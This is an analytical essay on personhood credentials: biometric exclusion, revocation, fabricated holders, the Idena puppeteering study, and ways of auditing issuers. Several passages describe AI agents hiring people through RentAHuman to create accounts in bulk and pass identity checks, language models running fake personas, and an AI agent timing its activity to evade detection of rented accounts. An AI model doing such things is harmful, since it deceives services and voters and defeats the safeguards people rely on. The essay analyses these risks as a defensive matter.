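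The economist Jean Drèze and two co-authors object in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that summaries of the study gave the impression that it provides experimental evidence that authentication cut leakage, "when it does nothing of the sort". They are right that this evidence is not experimental. The state introduced the stock deductions everywhere at once, so the estimated fall in leakage depends on comparing the months before and after. The estimated loss to households without a linked number does come from the randomised comparison, so it is the more secure finding.

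Nobody had to intend for these households in Jharkhand to go without grain. The officials were trying to stop theft, and the machine applied the same rule to everyone. But the loss fell on people whose paperwork was incomplete, who were probably also the least able to complain. Jharkhand did at least let any household member with a linked number collect the whole family's ration. A personhood credential can't offer that safeguard, because a relative's fingerprint doesn't show that Ines hasn't already enrolled.

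### The same barriers in a personhood credential

Requiring applicants to enrol in person protects an issuer against AI fakes, but some of them have to travel a long way. If someone loses a day's pay because the nearest iris scanner is four hours away, the lost pay works much like a poll tax. The issuer decides where to put its offices, so it can make enrolment expensive for a whole region without refusing anyone.

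**Scanners** fail in two ways. Some people can't give a usable scan, such as labourers with worn fingertips or people with certain eye conditions. Others give a good scan but are refused as duplicates because the system wrongly matches it with someone else's. The credential limit creates this second problem, because to enforce it the issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled. If two different people's scans match by mistake once in a trillion comparisons, the billionth applicant has about a one in a thousand chance of a false match. By the time a billion people had applied, about half a million would have been wrongly turned away. With 18 million people, roughly World's current size, the total would be about 160, so a pilot would hardly reveal the problem. The issuer could require a closer match before refusing anyone, but then more people could enrol twice.

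Privacy protections make such a mistake harder to correct. If the system wrongly matches Ines with an existing record, she has to show that the record belongs to someone else. If the issuer has deleted that person's name and photograph, as a good design requires, it has little left to check her claim against.

Phones are a barrier even for people who own one. In *The Digital Identity Event Horizon*, Diehm and Royer (2026) criticise the assumption that each device has one user, since siblings, partners and neighbours share phones in much of the world. Their report is openly a polemic against current digital identity, but sharing matters for any credential stored on a phone. If the wallet app accepts only one person per device, a second member of the household can't enrol on it. If it accepts several, whoever controls the phone can use everyone's credentials.

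Better forgeries will lead issuers to turn away more real people. Adler and colleagues recommend reconsidering how far to trust selfie checks without other evidence. An issuer that keeps using selfies has to raise the pass mark as fakes improve. Suppose a face check gives real applicants an average score of 80 and fakes an average of 40, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. To stop 99% of fakes, the issuer needs a pass mark of about 63, which turns away 5% of real people. If better AI raises the fakes' average to 50, the pass mark has to rise to about 73, which turns away 25% of real people.

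The issuer could switch to stronger evidence instead, such as a passport chip or a visit to an office. Hardly anyone with a passport would be wrongly rejected, but people without one would have to travel to an office. So as AI improves, proof of personhood becomes more necessary but also harder to get, probably for people who already struggle with documents.

Automated systems can also leave room for discretion. Companies that verify identities often use software to rate each applicant's risk, and those rated high-risk face extra checks. Ines might get through with a selfie, while someone with a foreign surname or a cheap phone has to book an interview. As in Louisiana, whoever decides which applicants get the harder test can shape the result, even if the pass mark for each test is the same for everyone who takes it.

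### Telling deliberate exclusion from error

A higher refusal rate for one group doesn't prove that anyone intended it, since Jharkhand's machines produced such a rate without intent. Comparing people who presented equally good proof gives better evidence. In Louisiana, registrars failed Black applicants whose answers were better than ones they accepted from white applicants. Careless marking would have produced mistakes in favour of both groups, but Wisdom found that the mistakes consistently favoured white applicants. In 1965 the Supreme Court found, in an opinion by Justice Hugo Black, that registrars in the parishes that used the test had let virtually all white applicants register.

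Soon after Black registration began to rise, Louisiana's registrars started using a test they had ignored for three decades. A former registrar testified that the chairman of the legislature's segregation committee had told her to use the "hard cards" for Black applicants. Some white applicants had seen a sample card with the approved answer, and one signed it by mistake. Wisdom concluded that these incidents, each of which might have been one official's fault, together amounted to a state policy.

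For a personhood credential, this kind of evidence would be records of which check each applicant faced, what they submitted and why the issuer refused them. Assigning applicants to officers at random would show whether some officers refuse far more people than others. But an issuer that protects privacy keeps few records and has no reason to ask about religion or ethnicity, so neither it nor a court can calculate refusal rates for each group. Outsiders could send volunteers with matching documents but different names or accents and compare the results. The duplicate check is harder to test this way, because each volunteer can enrol only once.

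The response to a known failure also helps show whether the exclusion is deliberate. Jharkhand abandoned its stock deductions within months, whereas Louisiana replaced each rule it lost in court with another that had the same effect. When the federal government sued over the understanding test, the state board introduced a "citizenship" test, and the Supreme Court barred the new test in the affected parishes unless everyone there registered again. Assam is harder to classify. The original mistakes seem to have resulted largely from the huge amount of paperwork, but withholding the rejection slips for seven years is a choice. An issuer that learns its scanner fails for an unpopular group can likewise leave it unrepaired, and the group remains excluded without anyone ordering it.

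## Taking a credential away

Suppose the tax office accepts Ines, and for two years she uses her credential to post on the forum, book tickets and date. Losing it now could hurt her more than being refused at the start would have, because she has accounts and a reputation that depend on it. She could lose it in several ways, some of which don't require anyone to decide against her. The table assumes that her issuer uses Porcelli's tokens and replaces its signing key every 30 days, except in the row on bans, because a ban needs a nullifier.

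| What happens | Who causes it | When Ines is cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The state revokes the identity record behind her credential | The state | When her remaining tokens expire, within 30 days |
| The issuer refuses to renew | The issuer | The same |
| Her passport or residence permit lapses | Often nobody in particular | The same |
| She loses her phone and can't recover what was on it | An accident or a thief | At once |
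| A service bans her nullifier | The service | At once, but only there |
| A list keeper removes her issuer | Whoever maintains the list | When services update their lists |
| The issuer shuts down | The issuer, its creditors or a regulator | When its last key expires |

### How the epoch sets the speed

An issuer that signs tokens without seeing them can't later pick out Ines's tokens and cancel them. If the state revokes her identity record on day 10 of a 30-day epoch, the issuer refuses her next refill, but the tokens she already holds work for up to 20 more days. Someone whose record was revoked on a random day would keep access for about 15 days on average, or less if they ran out of tokens. *Clear Human Web* therefore describes the state's power to stop a person as "bounded by the epoch".

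The same delay helps a thief, who can use stolen tokens until the key expires. A one-day epoch would limit the thief to hours, but it would also let a government silence protest organisers overnight, before a journalist or a judge could react.

Shorter epochs also mean more renewals, each of which can go wrong. Suppose one renewal in a thousand fails by mistake, independently of the others. With monthly renewal, about 1.2% of holders would have at least one failed renewal in a given year. With daily renewal, about 31% would, though most of those holders could presumably try again and lose little.

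The delay also depends on the issuer keeping to its schedule. An issuer that wanted to cut Ines off sooner could replace its key early, which would cancel everyone's tokens, and then issue new ones to everyone except her. Millions of browsers would detect the change, but the issuer could call it a security measure, since keys are sometimes replaced early for that reason.

When the tax office publishes a list of keys, it takes away Ines's credential by leaving her key off the next list. If the forum asks for proof only when people join, she keeps her account. If it asks again every epoch, she loses the account as soon as the new list replaces the old one.

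### Refusing a person and silencing an account

Suppose an anonymous account on the forum accuses a minister of taking bribes from a bus company. The tax office can't revoke the account's credential, because it can't tell whose it is. Only the forum can decide whether to ban the account. But if the minister already suspects Ines, the office can refuse to renew her credential, since it needs only her name to do so.

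Refusals could even help the minister find the writer. Suppose there are 200 suspects and the forum requires fresh proof every epoch. The tax office refuses 100 of the suspects. If the account stops posting, the writer is probably in that half, and if it keeps posting, in the other. The office restores everyone it refused, then refuses half of the remaining suspects. Eight rounds are enough to narrow the list to one person, which would take about eight months with 30-day epochs and little more than a week with daily ones.

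Unlinkable pseudonymity doesn't prevent this, because nobody has to connect two pseudonyms. The method is clumsy, since a hundred people would notice the first refusal, and a writer who took occasional breaks would make the results unreliable. But an office known for technical faults might use it without raising suspicion.

### Punishment: Nicaragua in 2023

Most critics of Nicaragua's government wrote, preached or campaigned under their own names, so the government didn't have to search for them. Before dawn on 9 February 2023, it put 222 political prisoners on a plane to the United States. *Exile and civil death* (2023), a report by the international human rights federation FIDH, describes how a court announced that they were "traitors to the homeland" while they were in the air. The National Assembly passed a law that day to take nationality from anyone given that label, and the court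 applied it to all 222 the next day.

A bishop who had refused to board the plane also lost his nationality, and 94 more people, including journalists, academics and human rights defenders, lost theirs on 15 February. None of the 317 had any warning or a chance to defend themselves. The constitution still forbade taking nationality from people born Nicaraguan, and the amendment to allow it needed a second vote the following year.

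The loss of nationality then affected people's records in other registers. By August 2023 officials had refused to give at least 43 of the 317 people copies of documents such as birth certificates, telling them the records "did not exist". A former university rector and his siblings sold their late mother's house in 2022, but the buyer couldn't register it because the rector's name was on the deed. Vilma Núñez, a human rights defender who stayed in Nicaragua, had collected a pension for 22 years when staff told her she was no longer in the system. FIDH isn't a neutral observer, because Núñez is one of its senior officials, but it draws heavily on UN reports.

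The UN Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua (2025) counted 452 people who lost their nationality by court order between February 2023 and September 2024. The government also used quieter methods. The group found that many others abroad couldn't renew their passports or get other papers, which left them stateless in practice. Largaespada (2026), in *El 97.5% de los trámites consulares de nicaragüenses en el exilio*, reports on a study in which 97.5% of exiles' requests to Nicaraguan consulates got no favourable answer. Nearly half of those surveyed avoided the consulates for fear of reprisals. The 97.5% figure may not hold for all Nicaraguans abroad, because the study covers exiles, whom the government has most reason to turn away.

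In Rivas's *Reed Brody*, an interview with a member of the UN group, Brody says people in this second position are often worse off because they can't prove they lack citizenship. The 317 could at least show another government a court decision. An issuer that wanted to avoid attention would have the same reason to let Ines's credential lapse instead of revoking it.

Spain and several Latin American countries offered the 317 citizenship, so some of them found another state to vouch for them. But JURIST's *US authorities detain Nicaraguan political exiles stripped of citizenship* (2026) reports that US immigration authorities had detained at least eight of the exiles, some of whom had asylum claims pending. Nicaragua has also strengthened the legal basis for revoking nationality. Its new constitution lets the authorities do so for "treason", according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026;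 Nicaragua* (2026).

### Mass review: Kuwait since 2024

In March 2024 a Kuwaiti government committee began to withdraw citizenship after reviewing old files. The emir dissolved parliament that May, which removed the main body that might have objected. At first the committee looked mostly for forged papers and for people with a second nationality, which Kuwait forbids. It then turned to whole categories of people, especially foreign women who had become citizens by marrying Kuwaitis. By May 2025 the news agency AFP had counted more than 37,000 people who had lost citizenship since the previous August, at least 26,000 of them women. That was roughly one in forty of Kuwait's approximately 1.5 million citizens.

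One woman told AFP that she learned she was no longer Kuwaiti when her card was declined after an exercise class. The bank had frozen her account because she had lost her nationality. Many of these women had given up their original nationality, as Kuwait required, and so became stateless. The government later let many of them keep jobs and benefits while they tried to regain their original nationality.

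Kuwait has continued to withdraw citizenship. Arab Times' *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals* (2026) covers decrees published in the official gazette in June. Another 415 people, including a billionaire, lost their citizenship in October, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported the latest group on 6 December.

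Kuwait has good reason to remove forged files, and an issuer of personhood credentials would have to do the same, since invented people weaken the credential limit. But most of the women had committed no fraud. They had qualified under a rule that the state later abandoned, and in the review the state applied its new view to old grants. A person who became a citizen through a relative can also lose citizenship when the relative does. A vouching system would similarly spread the loss if it cancelled the credentials of everyone a dishonest member had vouched for.

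### Review and error: India's electoral rolls since 2025

On 24 June 2025 India's Election Commission ordered a "special intensive revision" of the country's electoral rolls, starting with Bihar, a poor eastern state due to vote that November. Officials had about a month to collect a new form from each of Bihar's 79 million registered voters. Most people who hadn't been on the 2003 roll also had to prove they were eligible. The commission listed eleven acceptable documents, such as passports and school certificates, but left out the two that poor people were most likely to have, the Aadhaar identity card and its own voter card.

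The draft roll of 1 August omitted about 6.5 million people, or 8% of the total. The commission said that 2.2 million of them had died, 3.6 million had moved away or couldn't be found, and 700,000 were registered more than once. These explanations are plausible for many of the missing people, because the old rolls were out of date and millions of Biharis work in other states. But outsiders couldn't check the explanations, since the commission didn't publish a list of the missing names with reasons. At a Supreme Court hearing that month, the activist Yogendra Yadav produced two people whom officials had recorded as dead.

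On 14 August the Court ordered the commission to publish the names and the reasons, and in September it ordered officials to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, though not of citizenship. The final roll, published on 30 September, had 74.2 million names. Officials had added about 2.15 million people since the draft and removed another 366,000. The additions included new voters as well as people whom the draft had missed, so we can't tell from them how many of the first deletions were mistakes.

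In November 2025 the commission moved on to nine states and three territories with about 510 million voters. Their draft rolls left out about 65 million people, including nearly 29 million in Uttar Pradesh. In West Bengal, software flagged more than 12 million voters for "logical discrepancies", such as a parent recorded as less than fifteen years older than their child. Such a discrepancy may come from a false claim of descent or from a clerk's typing error twenty years ago. In January 2026 the Supreme Court ordered officials to display the flagged names in public places and let people respond with documents.

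Anyone who failed to return the form dropped off the roll, so India's commission could remove people without accusing them of anything. A personhood credential that holders must renew has the same default. The forgetful, the sick and people working far from home would lose theirs along with the dead. An issuer could reduce this by renewing automatically unless it had evidence against a holder, but dead people's credentials and stolen ones would then stay in use for longer.

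Which safeguards are likely to work depends on why a credential was taken away. Published reasons and a quick way to correct records help someone whom a clerk has mistakenly marked as dead. They do little for a Nicaraguan journalist whose accurate record the government deliberately changed, or for a woman married to a Kuwaiti who, like Deguis in the Dominican Republic, lost her citizenship because of a new rule.

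### Lost phones and lapsed documents

The most common cause of loss may be a phone left on a bus. Adler and colleagues write that this shouldn't permanently lock anyone out of vital services, but they also explain why the problem is hard to fix. Making replacement difficult would hurt honest people who lose their phones, but if it is easy, Ines can report a false loss and keep both credentials, which defeats the credential limit. Easy replacement also makes a stolen credential less useful to a thief, because its owner can quickly cancel it.

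An issuer can tell an honest claim from a false one more easily if it records which credential belongs to whom. Adler and colleagues expect a sole issuer to face the most pressure to keep such records, because people who lose its credential can't get one from another issuer. They think keeping these records could be worth the loss of privacy, as long as the issuer still can't see where people use their credentials.

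Larkin and DiResta find the same problem in wallets that promise users full control, because the ways of recovering a lost key often reduce that control. Proof of Humanity, one project they describe, lets members recover an identity after losing their wallet, but it also requires them to post a public video of themselves. The video presumably makes a claimant easier to check, but it gives up much of the member's privacy.

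Ordinary changes in a person's life can have the same effect as a lost phone. If Ines moves abroad, her tax number may lapse. An issuer that is stricter about matching records might refuse her after she changes her name, while one that counts passport numbers might give her a second credential when she renews her passport. Adler and colleagues add that fear of losing access after such a change may itself burden people, even if they can regain it.

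### Bans that outlast the account

A service can come close to revoking a credential without the issuer's help. When the forum bans Ines's nullifier, she can't return under another name while she keeps the same secret. Adler and colleagues count this as a benefit because it lets a forum enforce its rules against people who impersonate others or run fraudulent AI agents. They also propose that someone who fails to deal with harm caused by their own agent could temporarily lose the right to vouch for agents on that service.

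They acknowledge that the same power would affect people who broke a rule by accident, and that it would help services enforce controversial policies. Even if a platform with 100 million members wrongly banned only one in 10,000 each year, it would shut out 10,000 people. Today many of them would open another account, which offsets much of the harm from bad moderation.

If a thief uses Ines's phone to post spam, the forum bans her nullifier. If she then recovers her old secret from a backup, the ban still applies. Letting her switch to a new secret would free her from the ban, but spammers could then escape their bans by claiming to have lost a phone.

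A ban at least doesn't spread to the dating site, where Ines has a different nullifier. The pseudonyms planned in *Clear Human Web* would also limit how long a ban lasts, because each pseudonym would last only one epoch. That seems about right for a rude comment, but a dating site would want to keep a stalker out for longer than a month.

### When an issuer closes

An issuer that shuts down eventually cuts off all its holders, regardless of their conduct. Larkin and DiResta warn that private issuers may go out of business and leave people scrambling for a replacement. Regulators can also force an issuer to stop, and this has happened to World more than to any other issuer.

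In 2025 Colombia ordered the "immediate and permanent closure" of World's operation there for breaking data protection law. The regulator's objections included the way World obtained people's consent to iris scans. Spain had ordered a temporary stop in March 2024 after complaints that World gave people too little information, scanned minors and didn't let people withdraw consent. Kenya's government suspended the project in 2023, and in May 2025 the country's High Court ruled that World had failed to assess the privacy risks properly and had used cryptocurrency to induce consent. The court gave World seven days to delete Kenyans' biometric data. In November 2025 Thailand ordered the deletion of about 1.2 million people's iris data.

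World has generally replied that it follows local law, that taking part is voluntary, and that the Orb deletes its images once it has turned them into a code. It says it splits each code among several organisations so that no single one can read it. It accused the Spanish regulator of circumventing EU law and making misleading claims, but a Spanish court refused to lift the order. In December 2024, Bavaria's regulator, which leads on World for the EU, demanded a better way to delete data. World appealed, arguing that its new system had made the data anonymous.

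The orders affected existing holders less than new applicants. They covered the collection and storage of biometric data and didn't require Tinder or any other service to reject World IDs. A World ID is stored on its holder's phone and doesn't show where the person enrolled, so closing the Orbs in Colombia didn't by itself disable it. But a Colombian who later needed an Orb, perhaps to replace a lost credential, would have to go abroad. A government could use this dependence on hardware against dissidents. Adler and colleagues point out that if a credential depends on special hardware, a hostile state can keep that hardware out of the country.

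Deletion orders create a harder problem, because the issuer keeps iris codes to recognise people who try to enrol twice. If World deletes 1.2 million Thai codes but leaves the credentials valid, those people can enrol again elsewhere and hold two. Cancelling the credentials too would punish people who did nothing wrong. Adler and colleagues suggest that holders might have a right to make an issuer forget them, which would raise the same problem with each request. World introduced such an option in 2024, with a six-month waiting period to make it less useful for enrolling twice.

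An issuer can close gradually, giving its users time to move. GOV.UK Verify, the British government's former login system, relied on private companies to check people's identities. In 2020 three of the remaining five stopped taking new users, and people already enrolled with them had about a year to register with one of the other two. By contrast, if an issuer of 30-day tokens went bankrupt and nobody took over its signing key, its holders would have at most a month.

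## Credentials for people who do not exist or do not act for themselves

Ines can lose influence over the bus route even if nobody interferes with her credential. Her one vote would count for less if the tax office issued credentials for people who don't exist, or if someone paid her neighbours to use their credentials.

### How an issuer could invent people

An official at the tax office can create a false holder by generating a secret and a public key, as Ines's phone did, and adding the public key to the published list. The forum can't tell the false holder's proof from Ines's. A dishonest issuer of Porcelli's tokens doesn't need to add anyone to a list. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that it can sign tokens without checking a wallet, or sign more than its limit allows. Every site that accepts the issuer then admits programs as people until the list keeper removes the issuer's key.

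A single bribed clerk, or an intruder who got hold of the signing key, could issue credentials for people who do not exist. Adler and colleagues add that an issuer may become less trustworthy over time, for instance because its staff change. Some applicants could also cheat without inside help. In a vouching system, a person with several separate circles of friends may be able to get a credential through each.

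Unlinkability protects false holders as well as Ines. Suppose the office admits after a vote that some keys were false, and identifies them. The organisers can't remove the votes cast with those keys unless the culprit hands over the secrets, because only the secret behind a key connects it to a vote. If they had the secrets, they could calculate the nullifiers and strike out the matching votes. Otherwise they would have to delete the false keys and hold the vote again.

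AI makes false credentials more valuable. If one employee can run 50 accounts convincingly, 200,000 accounts need 4,000 employees, any of whom might talk to a journalist. With language models, a handful of people could run them all. Each false person could spend the months before a vote arguing on the forum, reviewing restaurants and buying things, to build an ordinary-looking history. Adler and colleagues expect that readers may trust statements from verified accounts more and discount the rest, so a false credential would also make the same post more persuasive.

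### Reversing a close vote

Suppose a country with 10 million adults uses personhood credentials for a national online vote. Eight million adults have enrolled, and 6 million of them vote. "Yes" wins by 51% to 49%, a margin of 120,000 votes. If the issuer creates 200,000 false credentials and uses them all to vote "no", "no" wins by 80,000.

Only one credential in 41 would be false, and the published figures would look normal. There would be 8.2 million credentials, still far below the number of adults, and turnout would rise from 75% to 75.6%.

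An issuer that also refused renewals could hide the change better. If it turned away 60,000 people who would have voted yes and created 60,001 false voters who voted no, the no side would win by one vote, and the number of credentials would rise by one. In practice it would have to guess how people would vote, perhaps from where they live, so it would need to refuse more than 60,000.

### Audits that could expose the false credentials

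In this example, comparing the number of credentials with the number of adults would not reveal the false credentials, because 2 million adults haven't enrolled. Regional totals would reveal them only if the issuer had assigned too many to one region.

A better check compares the keys with the evidence behind them. If the tax office had published 8.2 million keys but marked only 8 million tax numbers as used, the mismatch would expose the fraud. To hide it, the office could also mark 200,000 numbers belonging to adults who had never enrolled. An auditor could then pick used numbers at random and ask their owners whether they had enrolled. In a sample of 2,000, about 49 would belong to people who hadn't. A few people might forget that they had enrolled, but probably not that many.

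Some of the numbers' owners would discover the fraud when they applied for a credential. The office would already have marked the numbers of one in ten of the 2 million unenrolled adults. If 20,000 unenrolled adults applied in a month, the office would tell about 2,000 that they already had one. It could avoid complaints by quietly enrolling them anyway, but then it would again have more keys than used numbers.

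The office might use dead people's numbers instead, or invent new ones. An auditor could check the registers of births and deaths, unless the same government had falsified those too. A household survey doesn't depend on any official register. If 10,000 randomly chosen adults answered honestly, the survey would put enrolment at 80%, give or take 0.8 percentage points, while the published total implies 82%. Real surveys have other errors, so a gap this small would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove fraud.

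None of these checks requires anyone to know which key belongs to which person, so they are compatible with unlinkability. But checking a sample of owners does require the issuer to keep a record of whom it enrolled. If an issuer keeps only iris codes, an auditor can't contact the people enrolled and would have to examine the scanners instead. Adler and colleagues note that it is hard to confirm that proprietary scanners have no back doors, and that publishing the designs, as World has done, helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

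Porcelli's tokens are even harder to audit, because outsiders can't see how many the issuer has signed. An auditor could require the issuer to keep its signing key in a device that counts signatures. The auditor could then tell whether the issuer had signed too many tokens, but not whether each one had a real wallet behind it.

### Philadelphia's padded voter lists

At the start of the twentieth century, Philadelphia's Republican organisation controlled the assessors who compiled the city's voter lists. The journalist Lincoln Steffens reported in 1903 that they had padded the lists with children, dogs and people who didn't exist. Rudolph Blankenburg, a reformer who later became mayor, sent a registered letter to every voter listed in one small voting district. The post office returned 63% of the letters, including 61 of the 62 sent to one house.

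Blankenburg chose the district, so the 63% can't be applied to the whole city, and some of the missing voters had probably just died or moved. Steffens was also campaigning against the organisation. But people moving house at an ordinary rate can't explain 61 out of 62 letters being returned.

Blankenburg could do this because the voter list gave names and addresses. A published list of keys gives neither, so only an auditor with access to the issuer's enrolment records could repeat the test. Padding also takes less work with credentials, because whoever holds the false ones can vote from anywhere. In Philadelphia, somebody had to go to the polls under each false name, or an election official had to add the ballots.

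Pennsylvania responded in 1906 with a law requiring voters in its large cities to register in person, which made it harder for assessors to invent people on their own. In-person enrolment for a credential would have a similar effect only if someone independent of the issuer observed it.

### How many of an issuer's users are verified?

An issuer can also mislead services by announcing a large number of IDs. Humanity Protocol, a Hong Kong company, identifies people by their palms. Users first photograph a palm with a phone, and a separate infrared device then scans the veins. The company reported more than 8 million "Human IDs". Larkin and DiResta describe a leaked recording from June 2025 in which its founder, Terence Kwok, said that people had created nine million IDs but that "quite a lot" were bots. Kwok later told DL News that just under one million were verifiably human.

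Larkin and DiResta conclude that nearly 88% of the network could be bots. That is an upper limit, because many of the unverified IDs may belong to people who signed up but never had their palms scanned. World, which makes a similar distinction more openly, counted nearly 38 million users at the end of 2025 and had verified fewer than half of them. A service gets very little protection if it accepts any account from such an issuer without proof that the holder completed the checks.

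### Idena, where the people were real

Checking more carefully that each holder exists doesn't stop somebody else from controlling the holder's account. The best evidence comes from Idena, a small blockchain launched in August 2019 and designed to give every member one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows it until May 2022.

Idena tested its members with puzzles rather than documents or body scans. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photos in two orders, only one of which made sense as a story. Other members had made the puzzles, and bots failed to get fake accounts past them during the study period. Because everyone took the test at once, it was hard for one person to take it for several accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues think a few quick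 people managed two or three, but their evidence is only anecdotal.

Members who passed the test received tokens worth a median of about $14 per round. A fifth of these stayed locked in the account, which lost its verified status if the owner withdrew them. Anyone who bought an account risked having the seller, who still knew the secret key, withdraw the locked tokens and end its verified status. This discouraged people from selling accounts outright, but it didn't stop anyone from paying members to take the test.

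Soon many Idena accounts were sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment, which suggested that one program held all their keys. Modified copies of Idena's software let people take the test without seeing the key to their own account. In December 2020 an operator in Russia told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the tests for payment in local currency. Ohlhaver and colleagues call it puppeteering when someone else controls an account that a real person verified.

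Idena added warnings to the test screens, with little effect. In March 2021 it began letting members join pools openly. Each pool's operator ran one computer for all its members and decided how to share most of the rewards, while the pool got a single vote. An honest operator no longer needed members' keys, and outsiders could see which accounts belonged to each pool. But a pool was also cheaper to run than its accounts would have been separately. Pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022.

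To find out who controlled these accounts, Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that joined or left a pool at the same moment or one right after another. They also checked whether accounts had sent the operator rewards earned before they joined, whether the operator kept the rewards or passed them back, and who received the locked tokens when an account closed. All 31 pools showed signs that the operator held members' keys, with minor exceptions.

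They then counted pools that sent money to each other as one entity, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. In May 2022, these 23 made up less than 0.6% of the entities in the network but controlled at least 40% of its accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts.

### What Idena does and doesn't establish

The transactions are strong evidence that operators held the keys, but weaker evidence that members were puppets, since people sometimes knowingly leave a key with someone they trust. Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that voluntary arrangements on this scale would have led to advertisements and complaints, and they found neither. But members happy to earn a few dollars for a few minutes' work would have been silent too. The operators' own statements are more convincing. Those in Russia and Indonesia, who controlled about 14% of accounts, said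 they paid people to take the tests. An operator in Egypt posted a video of children taking part, though it is unclear whether anyone paid them.

The operators captured much of Idena's money but few of its votes. Each pool had only one vote, so the larger pools had 61% of accounts but about 2.4% of votes. Members outside any pool had 27% of accounts and about 89% of votes, and they used those votes to change how the network paid rewards. Ines's town couldn't limit each pool to one vote, because the forum can't detect which accounts share an operator.

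Idena was small, with 15,778 accounts at its peak, and many people joined for the money. People might be less willing to rent out a credential they also needed for banking or dating. But the 40% leaves out 84 medium-sized pools, which held another 21.5% of accounts and may have worked the same way. Two of the three authors hold Idena's tokens, including Nikulin, a founder. They may want to blame the original design, which Idena had replaced by the time they wrote, but the transactions are public, so anyone can check them.

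Idena re-tested its members every few weeks, which is one of the safeguards that Adler and colleagues require. Re-testing makes a stolen account hard to keep, but a paid member comes back and passes each time. The study was possible only because Idena's ledger was public. If the accounts had been unlinkable across services, as those of a personhood credential are, nobody could have traced the payments this way.

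### Paying people to pass identity checks

A buyer can now recruit people through an ordinary website. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks visible on 20 February 2026 on RentAHuman, a marketplace launched that month for AI agents to hire people. Eight tasks involved creating accounts in bulk, including one that offered up to $15 for a new email account registered with a phone service. Another five were paid sign-ups with cryptocurrency or financial companies, which required workers to pass an identity check.

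The $25 median that *Clear Human Web* quotes from this study covers every kind of task. The bulk-account tasks paid a median of $13 and the sign-ups $4. None of the tasks Mehta and Deshkumar describe involved supplying a personhood credential, though people would presumably sell credentials in the same way.

About a third of the tasks arrived through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so the study doesn't establish how many tasks came from AI agents acting on their own. It also found that workers filled less than 1% of the places offered. One of the researchers completed a small task and was never paid. A reporter had the same experience in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

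Workers were willing, since 87 people applied for one of the bulk-account tasks. Human clients have bought such work for years. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from the early 2010s that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. AI agents could make this easier to organise, because they can recruit, instruct and pay thousands of people without a manager for each group.

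### Who gains the power

False credentials mainly benefit the issuer, or whoever can bribe it or break into its systems. Each one costs almost nothing and the scheme needs few accomplices, but it adds nonexistent people to the totals, where an auditor could find them. Puppeteering needs no help from the issuer, and those audits would not detect it, because every holder is a real person who enrolled.

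In the national vote, 2 million holders didn't take part. Paying 120,001 of them $14 each to vote no would change the result and cost about $1.7 million. People might demand more than Idena's members earned, and any of them could tell a journalist. A worldwide credential would be easier to exploit, because the buyer could recruit wherever wages are lowest. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a 2023 report that sellers on Chinese websites were offering World accounts verified in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya.

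Cryptographers have designed a proof that whoever uses a key is free to use it however they like. This stops Ines from selling a binding promise to vote no, because she could always change her mind. But as Ohlhaver and colleagues point out, the proof can't show that the person using the key is the one who enrolled. If Ines has given a buyer her secret key, the buyer can produce the proof.

The credential limit makes people who use a service less willing to rent out their accounts. If Ines rents out her only forum account, she loses her voice there, while a neighbour who never reads the forum loses nothing by renting one out. The limit also makes each rented account more valuable, because a buyer can no longer get the same influence by opening free accounts. Even a scrupulous issuer can therefore increase the power of someone who can afford to rent accounts from credential holders.

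To detect rented accounts, Adler and colleagues suggest watching for users who are active at all hours, but an AI agent can easily limit its activity to normal waking hours. Services can stop accepting credentials from an issuer they discover is dishonest, but an operator who rents real people's accounts has no signing key to reject, so services would have to find and ban the accounts one at a time. Each ban would also shut out the person who had enrolled, who might not have understood what the operator was paying for.

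## From an issuer's leverage to lasting concentrated power

An issuer that turned away Ines, or invented 200,000 voters, could change the result of a vote. But the losing side could go to court, demand a new vote or replace the officials responsible. For credentials to give anyone lasting power over a country, five things would have to be true:

1. People need the credential to speak in public, receive an income, vote or use AI agents.
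2. A few bodies control who gets a credential, or which credentials count.
3. Those bodies can use this control selectively, and nobody can effectively resist.
4. Advanced AI means they no longer need the cooperation of the people they exclude.
5. The advantage then sustains itself.

If the first three premises hold, an issuer could ruin someone's life. If the other two also hold, the issuer could turn that ability to hurt individuals into a lasting hold on power. Because the argument needs all five, small disagreements about each premise can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 3% chance, while someone who gives each 80% should give it about 33%.

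### Premise 1: people need the credential

Hardly any large service yet requires a personhood credential from all its users, and public elections have their own registers. This could change most in how people receive income. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI replaced that labour, they argue, money would by default stop going mainly to workers, who might then depend on investments or a basic income from the government.

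A payment to every human needs some way to stop people from collecting it twice, and the credential limit provides one. World has had this use in mind for years. According to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, World's founders hope it could one day support democratic votes worldwide and help bring about a universal basic income paid for by AI. Adler and colleagues suggest more modestly that agencies might use credentials to screen out fraudulent benefit claims, and they warn that paperwork already keeps many eligible people from getting benefits.

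A national basic income would probably use legal identity rather than personhood credentials. Governments already pay pensions using tax numbers, and they have little reason to keep recipients anonymous. A personhood credential makes more sense for payments that cross borders or come from a private body, but nobody has yet funded such a payment large enough to live on.

Control over income matters because it would let an issuer control speech indirectly. Suppose Ines criticises the minister under her own name, and the tax office threatens to cancel her credential unless she stops. If she uses the credential only to post on the forum, the threat is weak, because obeying it would silence her anyway. But if her rent also depends on the credential, she will probably obey.

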